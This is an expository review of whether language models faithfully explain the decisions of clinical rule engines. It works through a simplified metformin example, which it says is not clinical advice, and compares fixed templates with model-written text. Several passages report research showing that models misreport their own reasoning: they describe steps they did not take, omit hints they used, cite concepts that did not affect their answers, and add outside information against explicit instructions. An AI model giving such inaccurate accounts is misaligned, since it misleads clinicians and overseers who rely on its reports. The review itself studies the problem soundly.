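# Whether language models faithfully explain the clinical decisions of rule engines

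## How a rule engine reaches a clinical decision, and what a faithful explanation of it is

Clinical decision support software uses a patient's record to produce advice about that patient, such as to stop a drug, order a scan or consider radiotherapy. One long-standing kind is the rule engine, a program that applies explicit if-then rules to recorded facts and always returns the same conclusion from the same facts. A related kind, the ontology reasoner, derives new facts from formal definitions of medical concepts and the relations between them. Both can record how they reached a conclusion, but few clinicians or patients would want to read that record in its raw form. Designers therefore add a step that turns it into ordinary sentences, and they increasingly use a language model for this step.

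*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a research system for planning treatment from clinical guidelines. A language model reads the clinical notes and fills in a fixed list of conditions. A rule executor then follows the guideline and returns the treatments it permits, and the language model writes the plan. The system uses rules because language models can take the wrong branch of a guideline even when they have the facts right. On one benchmark, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, agreed with the reference conclusions 83% of the time on its own and 96% of the time when rules made the decision. On another benchmark, the gain was about one percentage point.

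In such a system one program decides and another writes. The text may or may not give the reasons that the rules used.

### From facts to a decision

The patient in this example has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin, a common tablet for lowering blood sugar. The four rules below are simplified to show how a rule engine reaches a decision. They are not clinical advice.

- R1: if eGFR (a measure of kidney function) is below 30, there is a kidney bar to metformin.
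- R2: if the patient is due to receive intra-arterial contrast (dye injected into an artery for a scan) within 48 hours, there is a contrast bar to metformin.
- R3: if there is a kidney bar or a contrast bar, withhold metformin.
- R4: if the advice is to withhold metformin, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) is at least 9%, and the record holds no contraindication to insulin, suggest insulin.

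The patient has an eGFR of 27, an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries, which needs that dye) tomorrow, and an HbA1c of 9.4%. The record contains nothing about insulin.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. On each pass, the engine fires every rule whose conditions match the facts it holds, then adds the conclusions to those facts. It stops when a pass adds nothing new. On the first pass, R1 fires on the eGFR and R2 on the angiogram. Each adds a bar, and R3 requires only one, so R3 fires on the second pass and yields "withhold metformin". That conclusion lets R4 fire on the third pass.

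Backward chaining starts from a goal, such as establishing whether to suggest insulin. The engine finds the rule that could conclude this, R4, and turns its conditions into new goals. One condition is advice to withhold metformin, which can come only from R3. R3 needs one of two kinds of bar to metformin. A kidney bar can come only from R1, which needs an eGFR below 30, and the record has 27. The engine then returns to R4, checks the HbA1c, and reaches the condition about insulin.

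The engine treats that condition as met because it searches the record for a contraindication to insulin and finds none. A condition accepted because nothing in the record contradicts it is called a default assumption. Some rule languages distinguish default assumptions from positive findings. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes s(CASP), a backward-chaining system that has both default and classical negation. Default negation applies when the program cannot establish a statement, while classical negation requires explicit evidence that the statement is false. "No contraindication on record" is an example of default negation, whereas "the diabetes nurse checked and found no contraindication" would be classical. A default conclusion is also provisional. If someone later enters a severe insulin allergy, the engine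 withdraws its suggestion of insulin, although every fact it relied on is still true.

### The derivation

The derivation, also called the inference chain or trace, is the record of which facts and rules led the engine to its conclusion. For the metformin patient, it has six steps.

| Step | What the engine uses | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eGFR 27, which is below 30 | R1 | Kidney bar |
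| 2 | Angiogram tomorrow, hence intra-arterial contrast within 48 hours | R2 | Contrast bar |
| 3 | Kidney bar (step 1) | R3 | Withhold metformin |
| 4 | Contrast bar (step 2) | R3 | Withhold metformin, on a separate ground |
| 5 | No contraindication to insulin in the record | Default assumption | Proceed as if there is none |
| 6 | Withhold metformin (step 3 or step 4), HbA1c 9.4%, and the assumption in step 5 | R4 | Suggest insulin |

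Steps 3 and 4 lead to the same advice independently, since either the eGFR or the angiogram alone would be enough. Logicians call each of these two findings a minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts, none of which can be dropped, that settles the decision whatever the other facts are.

Whether the engine's own record includes both grounds depends on the engine's design. The forward pass found both, but the backward search could have stopped at the kidney bar without checking the angiogram. Arias and colleagues give a similar example from an eye clinic. Their program recommends an intraocular lens for Peter, a short-sighted student, partly because laser surgery is ruled out. Peter's shortage of money and his eligibility for a corrective lens each rule out surgery, but the justification that s(CASP) prints gives only the shortage of money. Its designers wanted short justifications,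 and finding every alternative would require extra search.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, kept a fuller record of its reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes its "history tree", which had a node for every goal and listed under each one the rules MYCIN had tried, with the reason for any failure. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules that had each raised its certainty, along with the user's earlier answer. Users could follow any link down to facts they had typed in themselves, for which MYCIN printed "You said so" and the question number.

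For the metformin patient, the full derivation has all six steps, including both bars. If a hospital checks explanations against a record that holds only the kidney route, an explanation that never mentions the angiogram will pass.

### What an ontology reasoner does differently

Step 2 of the derivation omits a small inference. The record contains the word "angiogram", but R2 is about intra-arterial contrast. A programmer can connect the two with another rule, or an ontology can define an angiogram as a procedure that uses such contrast, so that a reasoner can infer its use.

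SNOMED CT, a very large clinical terminology, works on the second plan. *Semantic validation of the use of SNOMED CT in HL7 clinical documents* (Heymans, McKennirey and Phillips, 2011) uses a release with 291,144 concepts and illustrates the reasoning with amoxicillin. In SNOMED CT, an amoxicillin tablet is defined as having amoxicillin as an active ingredient, amoxicillin as an aminopenicillin, and an aminopenicillin as a penicillin. A reasoner can derive from these definitions that the tablet contains a penicillin, even if nobody wrote that down. The derivation is a chain of definitions rather than the chain of fired rules that a rule engine produces.

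A reasoner infers only what the definitions imply, even where similar concepts are defined inconsistently. *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* shows that the definitions of "Dizziness present" and "Paralysis present" imply that both are kinds of "Clinical finding present", but the definition of "On examination - joint effusion present" does not. A medically literate writer would group the joint effusion with the others, and so give the reader a link that the reasoner did not infer.

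The two kinds of software also treat missing information differently. Reasoners that use OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, make an open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is simply unknown. Heymans and colleagues give the example of a patient who has a penicillin allergy but no named cause. The definition requires some penicillin to be the cause, so the reasoner infers that one exists and reports no gap. This works for questions about what concepts mean but not for checking documents for missing entries, so for those checks they interpreted the same definitions differently, treating whatever is absent from the document as missing. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner would not conclude "no contraindication" from the metformin patient's blank entry on insulin. If R4 required that conclusion, the reasoner would never suggest insulin.

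Clinical systems can combine the two approaches. *Lung Cancer Assistant* (Sesen, Peake and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype for the meetings at which hospital teams choose cancer treatments, with 84 rules from four published guidelines. The conditions of each rule defined a class of patients, such as those in stages I to III with good performance status, meaning that they are still fairly active. A reasoner worked out which classes a patient belonged to, and therefore which rules applied. A separate component then added up the arguments for and against each treatment and recommended the one with the most net support. A full explanation of the recommendation has to include both the patient's classes and the tally of arguments.

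### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to human readers, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision.

A doctor would probably accept this explanation for the metformin patient: "Metformin should stop because poor kidney function lets the drug build up, which can cause lactic acidosis." The pharmacology is sound, but R1 to R4 contain nothing about accumulation or acidosis, so the sentence is partly invented as an account of why the engine gave its advice. Conversely, if the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient's real eGFR is 72, a faithful explanation will still cite the 27 that the engine used. It will look wrong to anyone who knows the patient, which shows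 the clinician where the mistake came in. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by human-supplied correct answers, because an explanation has to work for wrong decisions too. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the real one.

Two of their other conclusions apply less well to rule engines. They hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation of a neural network approximates it and so loses something. Both arguments assume that the system being explained is opaque, and a rule engine is not opaque in that way. A pharmacist with the six-step table can check a paragraph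 against it line by line, and the paragraph can include all six steps without approximating any of them. Real derivations may be far longer, and a writer will then have to choose which steps to include, but the full list of steps is still known.

### Two questions that look alike

Most published doubt about machine-written explanations concerns self-explanation, where a language model makes a decision and then explains it. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's hidden computation. When a rule engine makes the decision, the model's explanation must match the engine's derivation instead. The text can be identical in both cases, which is no doubt why people apply findings from one to the other.

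*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many findings that language models misreport how they reached an answer. In one study, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits. In another experiment, researchers slipped the answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though researchers disagree about whether tests of this kind overstate the problem. The problem matters particularly in medicine because, of the 35 medical papers in their sample, Barez and colleagues found 14 that rested central claims on the assumption that a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it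 decided.

A language model's explanation of its own answer is hard to check because the correct explanation is usually unknown. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by deleting the words an explanation cites and seeing whether the answer changes. The results are hard to interpret because a language model may still label a review positive after every positive word has been deleted, or may change its answer because of a comma. Some researchers have built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken, but as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, this provides a known correct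 explanation only for those tasks.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more hopeful. It measures how much a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, such as one about the same heart patient at a different age. Self-explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even stronger models. This is good evidence that models have some privileged information about their own behaviour. The test is still indirect, because a gain in prediction shows that the explanation carries information about the hidden process but doesn't show which of its sentences are true.

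A rule engine's reasons can be determined exactly, because R1 either fired or did not. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) draws the same distinction: earlier tests compare an explanation with the model that wrote it, whereas this study compares it with an external rule system whose reasons a program can compute exactly. The rule systems in that study decide access to computer systems and eligibility for US public benefits, not treatment, but the principle requires only that the rules be explicit. Why the model wrote the explanation doesn't affect whether it is faithful. If a model mentions the kidneys only because texts about metformin usually do, that part of the explanation is still faithful if the kidney bar is in the derivation.

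Even with an exact reference, the comparison can be inexact, because a person or a program must read the prose and decide which reasons it gives. Arunkumar used a language model for this, and its readings agreed well with one person's hand labels (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The derivation may also be missing. *Moxia* (2026) describes a mathematics system that builds its explanations directly from the record of its steps, yet 10 of its 4,780 correct answers had no derivation to show.

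An explanation can faithfully report every step of a derivation and still be wrong about the patient, because the derivation may start from incorrect facts. In MedDEx, a language model extracts the starting facts. When Lu and colleagues used three small models and had rules compute lung cancer stages from the extracted facts, the exact stage was right in only 18% to 32% of cases. Much of that error presumably came from the extraction.

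The two questions also arise together in MedDEx. When the guideline leaves several treatments open, the language model chooses among them. The rules explain the shortlist, and a reader can check that explanation exactly. The reason for the final choice lies inside the model, so any account of it is a self-explanation and may be unfaithful. According to the published description, the model that writes the plan receives the record, the patient's conditions, the permitted decisions and the guideline text attached to them, but not the path the executor took through the guideline.

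### Soundness and completeness

A text can depart from a derivation by putting something in or by leaving something out, and it helps to have a word for avoiding each. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call an explanation sound when everything in it is true of the underlying system, and complete when it tells the whole truth about that system. They were designing an email program that explained how it sorted messages, but the definitions fit a rule engine with little change. A sound explanation adds nothing to the derivation. A complete one leaves out nothing needed: no fact, exception or independent reason that the derivation used. (The literature is not consistent here. Barez and colleagues use "sound" for reasoning that is logically correct, so that a faithful report of a badly written rule would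 fail their test and pass this one.)

This explanation for the metformin patient is both sound and complete: "Withhold metformin, because eGFR is 27 (the limit is 30) and also because of the contrast due tomorrow. HbA1c is 9.4%, at or above the 9% threshold, and the record shows no contraindication to insulin, so consider insulin." Adding the clause about lactic acidosis would make it unsound, though still complete. Omitting the eGFR would leave it sound but incomplete, and could do harm, because a patient who hears only about the contrast may reasonably restart metformin a few days after the angiogram, with an eGFR that is still 27.

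The default assumption is the easiest part to get wrong. Changing "the record shows no contraindication to insulin" to "the patient has no contraindication to insulin" may even make the sentence read better, but it presents missing information as a clinical finding. No step of the derivation supports that finding, and a clinician who believes it has no reason to ask the patient about contraindications.

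More complete explanations are longer, and Kulesza and colleagues add a third principle to their first two, which is not to overwhelm the reader. Describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes an explanation simpler but less sound, and mentioning only the ten most important of 10,000 features makes it shorter but less complete. They cite earlier work in which people understood a learning system best when they had the most complete explanations. Those people were ordinary users of consumer software, though, and a clinician between patients may be less willing to read a long explanation. With six steps, the conflict between completeness and length hardly arises. When a guideline has dozens of conditions, the designer of the explanation has to decide which ones a reader needs, and the derivation alone does not determine that.

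## The case for fixed templates instead of a language model

A rule engine's derivation already contains the reasons for its decision, so they only need to be put into sentences. Supporters of templates see no need to use a language model for this, since it can write any sentence, true or false. A template is a sentence written in advance, with slots that the software fills from the derivation. The explanation therefore contains only the template author's words and the engine's values. It will not mention lactic acidosis, for example, unless someone wrote that term into a template.

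A pharmacist can also read every template in a set of forty, for example, before the software goes into use. A language model may word each explanation differently, even on two runs for the same patient, so a pharmacist who approves a sample has not reviewed the wording of later explanations.

Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to explain MYCIN's behaviour. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter about TEIRESIAS, ranks accuracy first, comprehensibility second, and ease of use and speed third, and settles conflicts in that order. It describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to justify to a non-programmer. Davis could resist that temptation because people wrote the sentences TEIRESIAS used, but a language model may dress up an explanation without anyone having decided that it should.

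### Walking the rule tree in MYCIN

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history written from inside the project, describes a command called RULE, which displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the program's current question. The team realised that physicians could use the same display if it were in English.

MYCIN translated its rules into English part by part. The rules drew on a library of 60 building blocks, and Scott and colleagues describe how each block had its own template with blanks. Rule 009, for instance, used one block twice to test the organism's stain and shape, and another to draw the conclusion. The English version stated that a gram-negative, round organism gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" of *Neisseria*. MYCIN could translate a new rule made from the same blocks without anyone writing a sentence for it.

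Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW, which moved up and down the tree of goals that MYCIN had built by backward chaining. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN goes up one level to the goal that the question serves (finding the organism's category) and prints the rule that links the two. It sorts the rule's conditions into those already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and the one still open. A second WHY goes up another level, to the organism's identity. Typing HOW with the number of an established condition goes down to the rule or user's answer that established it.

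MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it looked up every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and found one, Rule 033. It then reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. In the metformin example, a clinician could ask why the engine had not suggested insulin for another patient and learn that the patient's HbA1c was 8.2%, below the 9% that R4 requires. A person or a program needs a record of failed rules to answer such a question.

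### Sentences for what the record lacks

s(CASP), a backward-chaining system, justifies its conclusions with trees, which the software turns into sentences almost symbol by symbol. The sign that links a conclusion to its conditions becomes "because", and the comma between conditions becomes "and". Default negation becomes "there is no evidence that", and classical negation becomes "it is not the case that". The software gives each predicate (a named property or relation, such as being pregnant) a stock sentence, which a programmer can replace by adding one line to the program.

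Arias and colleagues tried this with s(CASP) on a program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. To justify choosing ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug, the program printed the patient's disease stage, the diagnosis and the measurement behind the diagnosis. It also printed that there was no evidence of danger in taking the drug, because there was no evidence of past angioedema (a dangerous swelling) or of pregnancy. Another explanation tool, xclingo, listed only the positive findings for the same choice. A doctor reading the s(CASP) version can see which missing findings the advice relies on and check them. Producing the justification slowed the program by at most 15%, on a query that took about a third of a second.

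In s(CASP), "There is no evidence that the patient is pregnant" refers to a blank field, but it could also describe a negative test. Changing that one template line to "The record does not mention pregnancy" would remove the ambiguity for every patient.

### Explanations for patients

MYCIN and the heart failure program were written for doctors. Van Woensel, Scioscia and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support*, describe EXPLAIN, a framework for people who manage a chronic illness at home. Its rules are written in Notation3 (N3), a language for stating facts and rules about linked data, and it aims to turn their results into text that patients can read. The group's later framework, XAIN, builds its explanations from the logical proof of each recommendation. Van Woensel, Scioscia and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations of Symbolic Reasoning to Effect Patient Persuasion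 and Education*, applied it to advice for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, such as staying indoors when the risk of a flare-up is high. XAIN can retell the proof, contrast one outcome with another, or state what would change the advice. The group proposes to measure soundness and completeness, and whether the text persuades patients and changes their behavior.

*Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025), which two members of the group co-wrote, describes the procedure in more detail, using loan decisions and a different rule language. The software starts from a conclusion and checks whether someone entered it as a fact. If so, the software prints it. If not, the software finds the rule that produced it and repeats the check for each fact that the rule used. In one example, an applicant had monthly debts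 of $2,000 and an income of $5,000, a ratio of 0.4, and a rule refused anyone above about 0.35. The full trace printed the calculation, both rules and the limit. The simplified version read "Not Eligible because applicant1 has Type: Person and applicant1 has DTI Ratio: 0.4". This is all true of the derivation, but it lists being a person as a reason for refusal and omits the limit, so the applicant cannot tell how much debt to pay off.

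### The metformin patient in templates

Five templates are enough for the six steps of the metformin derivation. Braces mark the slots.

| Derivation | Template |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | There is a kidney bar because eGFR is {value}, below the limit of 30. |
| Step 2 | There is a contrast bar because the patient has an {procedure} {date}, which uses contrast in an artery. |
| Steps 3 and 4 | Withhold metformin. Grounds, each sufficient alone: {list of bars}. |
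| Step 5 | This assumes no contraindication to {drug}, because the record shows none. |
| Step 6 | Suggest {drug}, because the advice is to withhold metformin and HbA1c is {value}, at or above 9%. |

With the slots filled and the advice placed first, the software prints:

> The advice is to withhold metformin for two reasons, each sufficient alone. Metformin is barred on kidney grounds because eGFR is 27, below the limit of 30, and on contrast grounds because the patient has an angiogram tomorrow, which uses contrast in an artery. Insulin is suggested because metformin is being withheld and HbA1c is 9.4%, at or above the 9% threshold. This assumes the patient has no contraindication to insulin, because none is recorded.

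This text is not good prose, but it is sound and complete. It can only be as complete as the derivation, though. If the engine had recorded only the kidney bar, the text would omit the angiogram and read just as smoothly.

### The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine

The most detailed recent test of explanation without a language model comes from infectious disease. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that turns the output of an earlier diagnostic program into rule traces, recommendations and fixed-format reports. The earlier program, described in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), scores how closely a patient's record matches knowledge about a disease stored in a clinical knowledge graph (CKG), a network of linked medical facts. The explanation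 engine does not change these scores.

Its main idea is to distinguish three kinds of evidence that fail to support a diagnosis. Evidence is unobserved if nobody measured the feature, partly represented if the software could encode only part of the result, and inactive if the result is available but doesn't match the disease. In one patient's trace, with dengue as the candidate disease, thickened blood and a low platelet count both matched. The entry for low white cells was observed but inactive, so the report must not call it missing. The specific laboratory tests for dengue were unobserved. The engine may recommend a test only when the evidence is unobserved and a clinician-reviewed policy lists that test for that disease.

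Das and colleagues ran the system on public records of 11,289 patients, checking each for dengue, malaria and influenza. This produced 33,867 traces and about 1.7 million rows of evidence, of which roughly 6% were observed but inactive and 13% partly represented. In an audit of the exported files, all 203,202 scores they compared matched between the traces and the patient results, every piece of knowledge had a source, and every trace came with a report. Labels for the state of the evidence were consistent in 99.29% of rows. All 12,117 disagreements followed five repeated patterns in which one sheet recorded evidence as observed and another labelled it "missing", the confusion the engine is meant to prevent. The engine's own recommendations use the correct field, but other software using the export might not. The audit did not check whether the explanations were complete or medically correct.

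A smaller experiment tested whether the distinctions affect the advice. The researchers used 90 traces, covering 30 patients and the same three diseases, and changed how the software classified the evidence while holding the scores and policy fixed. Dropping only the label for partly represented evidence changed the wording of all 90 reports but no recommendations. Merging unobserved, partly represented and inactive evidence into a single "missing" state changed the recommended actions in 20 traces. It added 30 actions and removed 10, and all 10 removed actions were urgent reviews for warning signs.

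In each of those 10 traces, the patient had a partly encoded sign of thickened blood, a warning sign in dengue. Once the software counted that sign as missing, the rule for urgent review no longer fired, and a rule for incomplete records recommended fluids and rest instead. In 10 other traces, the change led the software to recommend laboratory tests for evidence it already partly had. The sample was small, and nobody has shown that these differences in the program's output left patients better or worse off. But "not measured" and "partly recorded" can lead to different advice, so a writer who treats the two phrases as synonyms may mislead the reader.

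Das and colleagues also planted five kinds of fault in each of the 90 traces, one at a time: an empty list of premises, a false fact about the patient, a nonexistent rule, a nonexistent source file, and a test outside the approved policy. A validating program caught all 450 faults and passed all 90 untouched traces. This is good evidence that software can detect invented content in a structured trace, but weaker evidence that it can detect omissions, because none of the faults removed only one premise, as an explanation that omitted the angiogram would.

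The engine's own traces are incomplete. Steps that list supporting, partial or critical evidence keep at most eight features, however many the program used. The step for supporting evidence also omits one condition its rule tested, that the match to the disease was above zero. When the engine recommends a dengue test, its stock reason includes the phrase "no test is invented", but the premises name only the disease and the test, not which evidence was missing. Das and colleagues therefore call the traces partial records of execution. They have not tested a language model as the writer, so their results support the fixed reports but don't show how a model would compare.

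*Explanation* warned that replaying a program's steps works for symbolic rules but explains little when the steps are arithmetic. For example, the dengue trace gives a similarity of 0.7062 and a disease score of 0.4993. A clinician can confirm that the report copied these figures correctly and still not know why they count for or against dengue.

### Stiff prose and the cost of upkeep

The usual complaint about templates is that they read badly, and the loan refusal is a fair example. Schiese, Perevalov and Both (2025) compared templates with text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, in *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*. The explanations covered software that answers questions by passing data between components. Three experts rated them out of five. For explanations of database queries, templates averaged 3.67 for both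 correctness and usefulness, while the models scored 4.50 to 4.72 for correctness and 3.78 to 4.11 for usefulness.

That result is less damaging than it looks. The query templates had no slots and were general descriptions of a type of query, so the models, which had the actual query, could be more exact. Explaining a component's output is closer to retelling a derivation, because the text must report particular values. On that task the templates averaged 3.70, GPT-3.5 3.59 and GPT-4 3.71, which is no real difference. In one example, the model-written text included a resource that was not in the data, gave a wrong score and left out a position that the template had reported. (A comparison using financial rules written in the language Vadalog comes closer still to the clinical case.)

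Upkeep is the stronger objection. Schiese and colleagues note that every new type of query needed a new handwritten explanation. MYCIN avoided this by using templates for the 60 building blocks, and s(CASP) avoids it with stock sentences. But more general templates read worse. For example, a programmer rewrote the stock sentence "'opera' holds (for A)" as "Bob goes to the opera". Designers must therefore choose between templates that need little upkeep and more readable ones that need attention whenever the rules change. That work seems manageable for a few dozen rules, such as the 84 in the lung cancer prototype, but may well not be for a hospital with thousands of rules from several suppliers.

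### Different readers

A single template gives a kidney specialist and a frightened patient the same sentence, but software can choose between templates. Dragoni, Donadello and Eccher tested such a system in *Explainable AI Meets Persuasiveness* (2020). People recorded their meals on a phone, and an ontology reasoner compared the entries with 220 rules of the Mediterranean diet. When someone broke a rule, the system used adaptable templates to produce a message that described the lapse and its consequences and suggested alternatives, such as fish instead of meat. These messages improved adherence to the rules more than plain notices of a broken rule.

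The study compared two kinds of template, so it does not show that templates suit readers as well as a language model would. The persuasive messages also include information that is not in the derivation. The reasoner finds that a person ate too much red meat, but the harm red meat does comes from a separate entry about that food in the ontology. Experts helped build the ontology, so the entry is not made up, but it is not why the rule fired. A careful template would separate the reason the rule fired from the information about harm.

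MYCIN let users choose their level of detail by asking further questions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the program did not treat questions as part of a dialogue, so users had to spell out every question in full, and that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Choosing the right answer from a fixed set is hard when the question is ambiguous.

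### When the template is wrong

No new reason can enter a fixed template while the software is running, but a person can write an unsupported one into it beforehand. If the template for step 5 read "The patient has no contraindication to insulin", every patient who received that advice would get the same unsupported assurance. A template can also go out of date. The template for step 1 contains the number 30, so if the hospital raised the limit in R1 to 45 and nobody edited the sentence, a patient with an eGFR of 40 would get the explanation "eGFR is 40, below the limit of 30". MYCIN avoided this error because it built its English text from the rule itself.

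Some explanations have gaps because the system never recorded the missing information. *Explanation* mentions that MYCIN's developers ordered the conditions in some rules so that the program would look into certain matters first. The system did not mark these rules, so TEIRESIAS could print one accurately and still leave the user puzzled about why the program had asked its questions in that order. William Clancey, who also worked on MYCIN, complained more broadly that its rules did not contain the medical knowledge that justified them.

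Errors in templates are easy to reproduce. A wrong sentence about an eGFR of 40 will appear each time a patient has that result, and the first pharmacist to notice it can have it corrected for everyone. Omissions from a fluent, accurate paragraph are harder to notice, because the reader has no particular reason to suspect that a feature or a second ground for the decision is missing.

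## The case for a language model that is given the full derivation

Like supporters of templates, supporters of a language model think the rule engine should make the decision, but they want the model to write the explanation. A model can adapt the same six steps to each reader, and it can answer follow-up questions that no template author foresaw.

Given the metformin derivation, a model might write this for the patient:

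> Please stop taking metformin for now. Your kidney test result was 27, and we stop this medicine below 30. The dye in tomorrow's scan is a second reason to stop, so please don't restart after the scan until we have checked your kidneys again. Your blood sugar has been high, so we are considering insulin. Your notes don't include any reason you can't have insulin, but tell us if you know of one.

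This is easier to read than the template version. It keeps both reasons for stopping and doesn't treat the blank entry on insulin as a finding. But R1 to R4 contain nothing about restarting metformin, so the model added that advice, though it may be sensible.

Supporters can tolerate some badly written explanations because they don't change the engine's decision. Explaining the decision is also easier for the model than making it, since the engine has already worked out which rules apply.

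There is less evidence that the model's prose serves readers better. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, had a model turn the output of a statistical predictor of death from acute heart failure into prose. On measures meant to reflect human judgement, the prose scored 0.807 and the usual display of each input's influence scored 0.558. But a display of numerical influences is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that a model writes better explanations than a good template.

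### When the model decides and explains itself

It would be simpler to let one model read the record, make the decision and explain it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested such explanations on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each of six models chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer stayed the same, they counted that concept as unused.

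In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o-mini answered that the baby would have low parathyroid hormone, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts affected the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts.

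The 23.3% figure probably understates how many of the reasons were real, because the test cannot distinguish a redundant reason from an invented one. Under the metformin rules, deleting the eGFR would leave the advice unchanged, since the angiogram is also a reason to withhold metformin. The test would therefore count the eGFR as unused, even though R1 had fired on it. Easy questions often contain several clues that are each sufficient, which may also be why correct answers scored lower.

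### What to give the model

A designer who leaves the decision to the rule engine still has to choose what to give the language model. The minimum is the engine's conclusion. If the model receives only the advice to withhold metformin, its explanation will be a guess, probably based on pharmacology.

The designer could instead supply the facts and the rules without the derivation. The model must then repeat the engine's inference before describing it, and may reason differently. Lu and colleagues tested this inference step for lung cancer, although they were studying decisions, not explanations. They gave a small model the same patient facts and disease stage that MedDEx's rule executor received, and asked it to choose the right treatment scenario. With only a list of scenarios, the model agreed with the reference 38.3% of the time. Adding the guideline's rules for each scenario raised this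 to 59.5%, and no further prompting improved on it. The rule executor reached 79.9%. A larger model would presumably do better, but whenever its inference differed from the engine's, its explanation would describe a decision the engine had not made.

Giving a language model extra material can also make its output worse. MedDEx's writing model scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference treatment plans when it received only the lung cancer guideline that the rules had selected, but 49.8 when it received all nine.

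The remaining choice is to supply the finished derivation, and its layout seems to matter. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, studied programs that plan projects and university degrees. In their main example, a student asks why a course called Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The software adds the student's wish to the timetable's constraints and finds a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold. This set contains the wish and eight constraints of the degree, including these:

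- Programming Fundamentals must come before Programming Techniques and before Object Oriented Programming, and the university teaches both of those only in spring.
- A student must take one of those two courses before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn.

The degree lasts six semesters and starts in autumn. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, the next course would fall in semester 6 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 7, after the degree ends.

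A model that receives the nine items as a plain list has to find this chain itself. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore put each constraint into a short template sentence and link any two that involve the same variables, forming what they call a graph of reasons. The model's explanations included more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors with the graph than without it. Nobody has shown the same for clinical rules, but a guideline with dozens of linked conditions would pose a similar problem.

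### Keeping the model to its material

Designers usually tell the model to add nothing. The prompts in NEURON contained explicit rules about what the model could use, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that it still added outside information. Their model was describing a statistical predictor, which leaves more to interpret than a list of fired rules does, but a designer still can't assume that a model will follow the instruction.

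*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a stricter design for a monitoring system outside medicine. Detectors decide what caused an incident, and a model on a local computer explains it to the operator. If the explanation breaks any of six automatically checked rules, or if the model fails to respond, the software prints a template instead. One rule requires every number in the explanation to match a number in the incident's facts, allowing for rounding.

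The template passes all six rules, so whatever the operator sees passes them too. But an explanation that passes can still be wrong. For example, "Metformin can continue because eGFR is 27 and the limit is 30" has the right numbers but the wrong conclusion. The designers rely on a human audit to check whether the sentences mean the right thing. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* proposes a similar arrangement for infectious disease, in which a model would receive a structured record of the diagnosis and a program would check disease names, figures and rule states before anyone saw the text.

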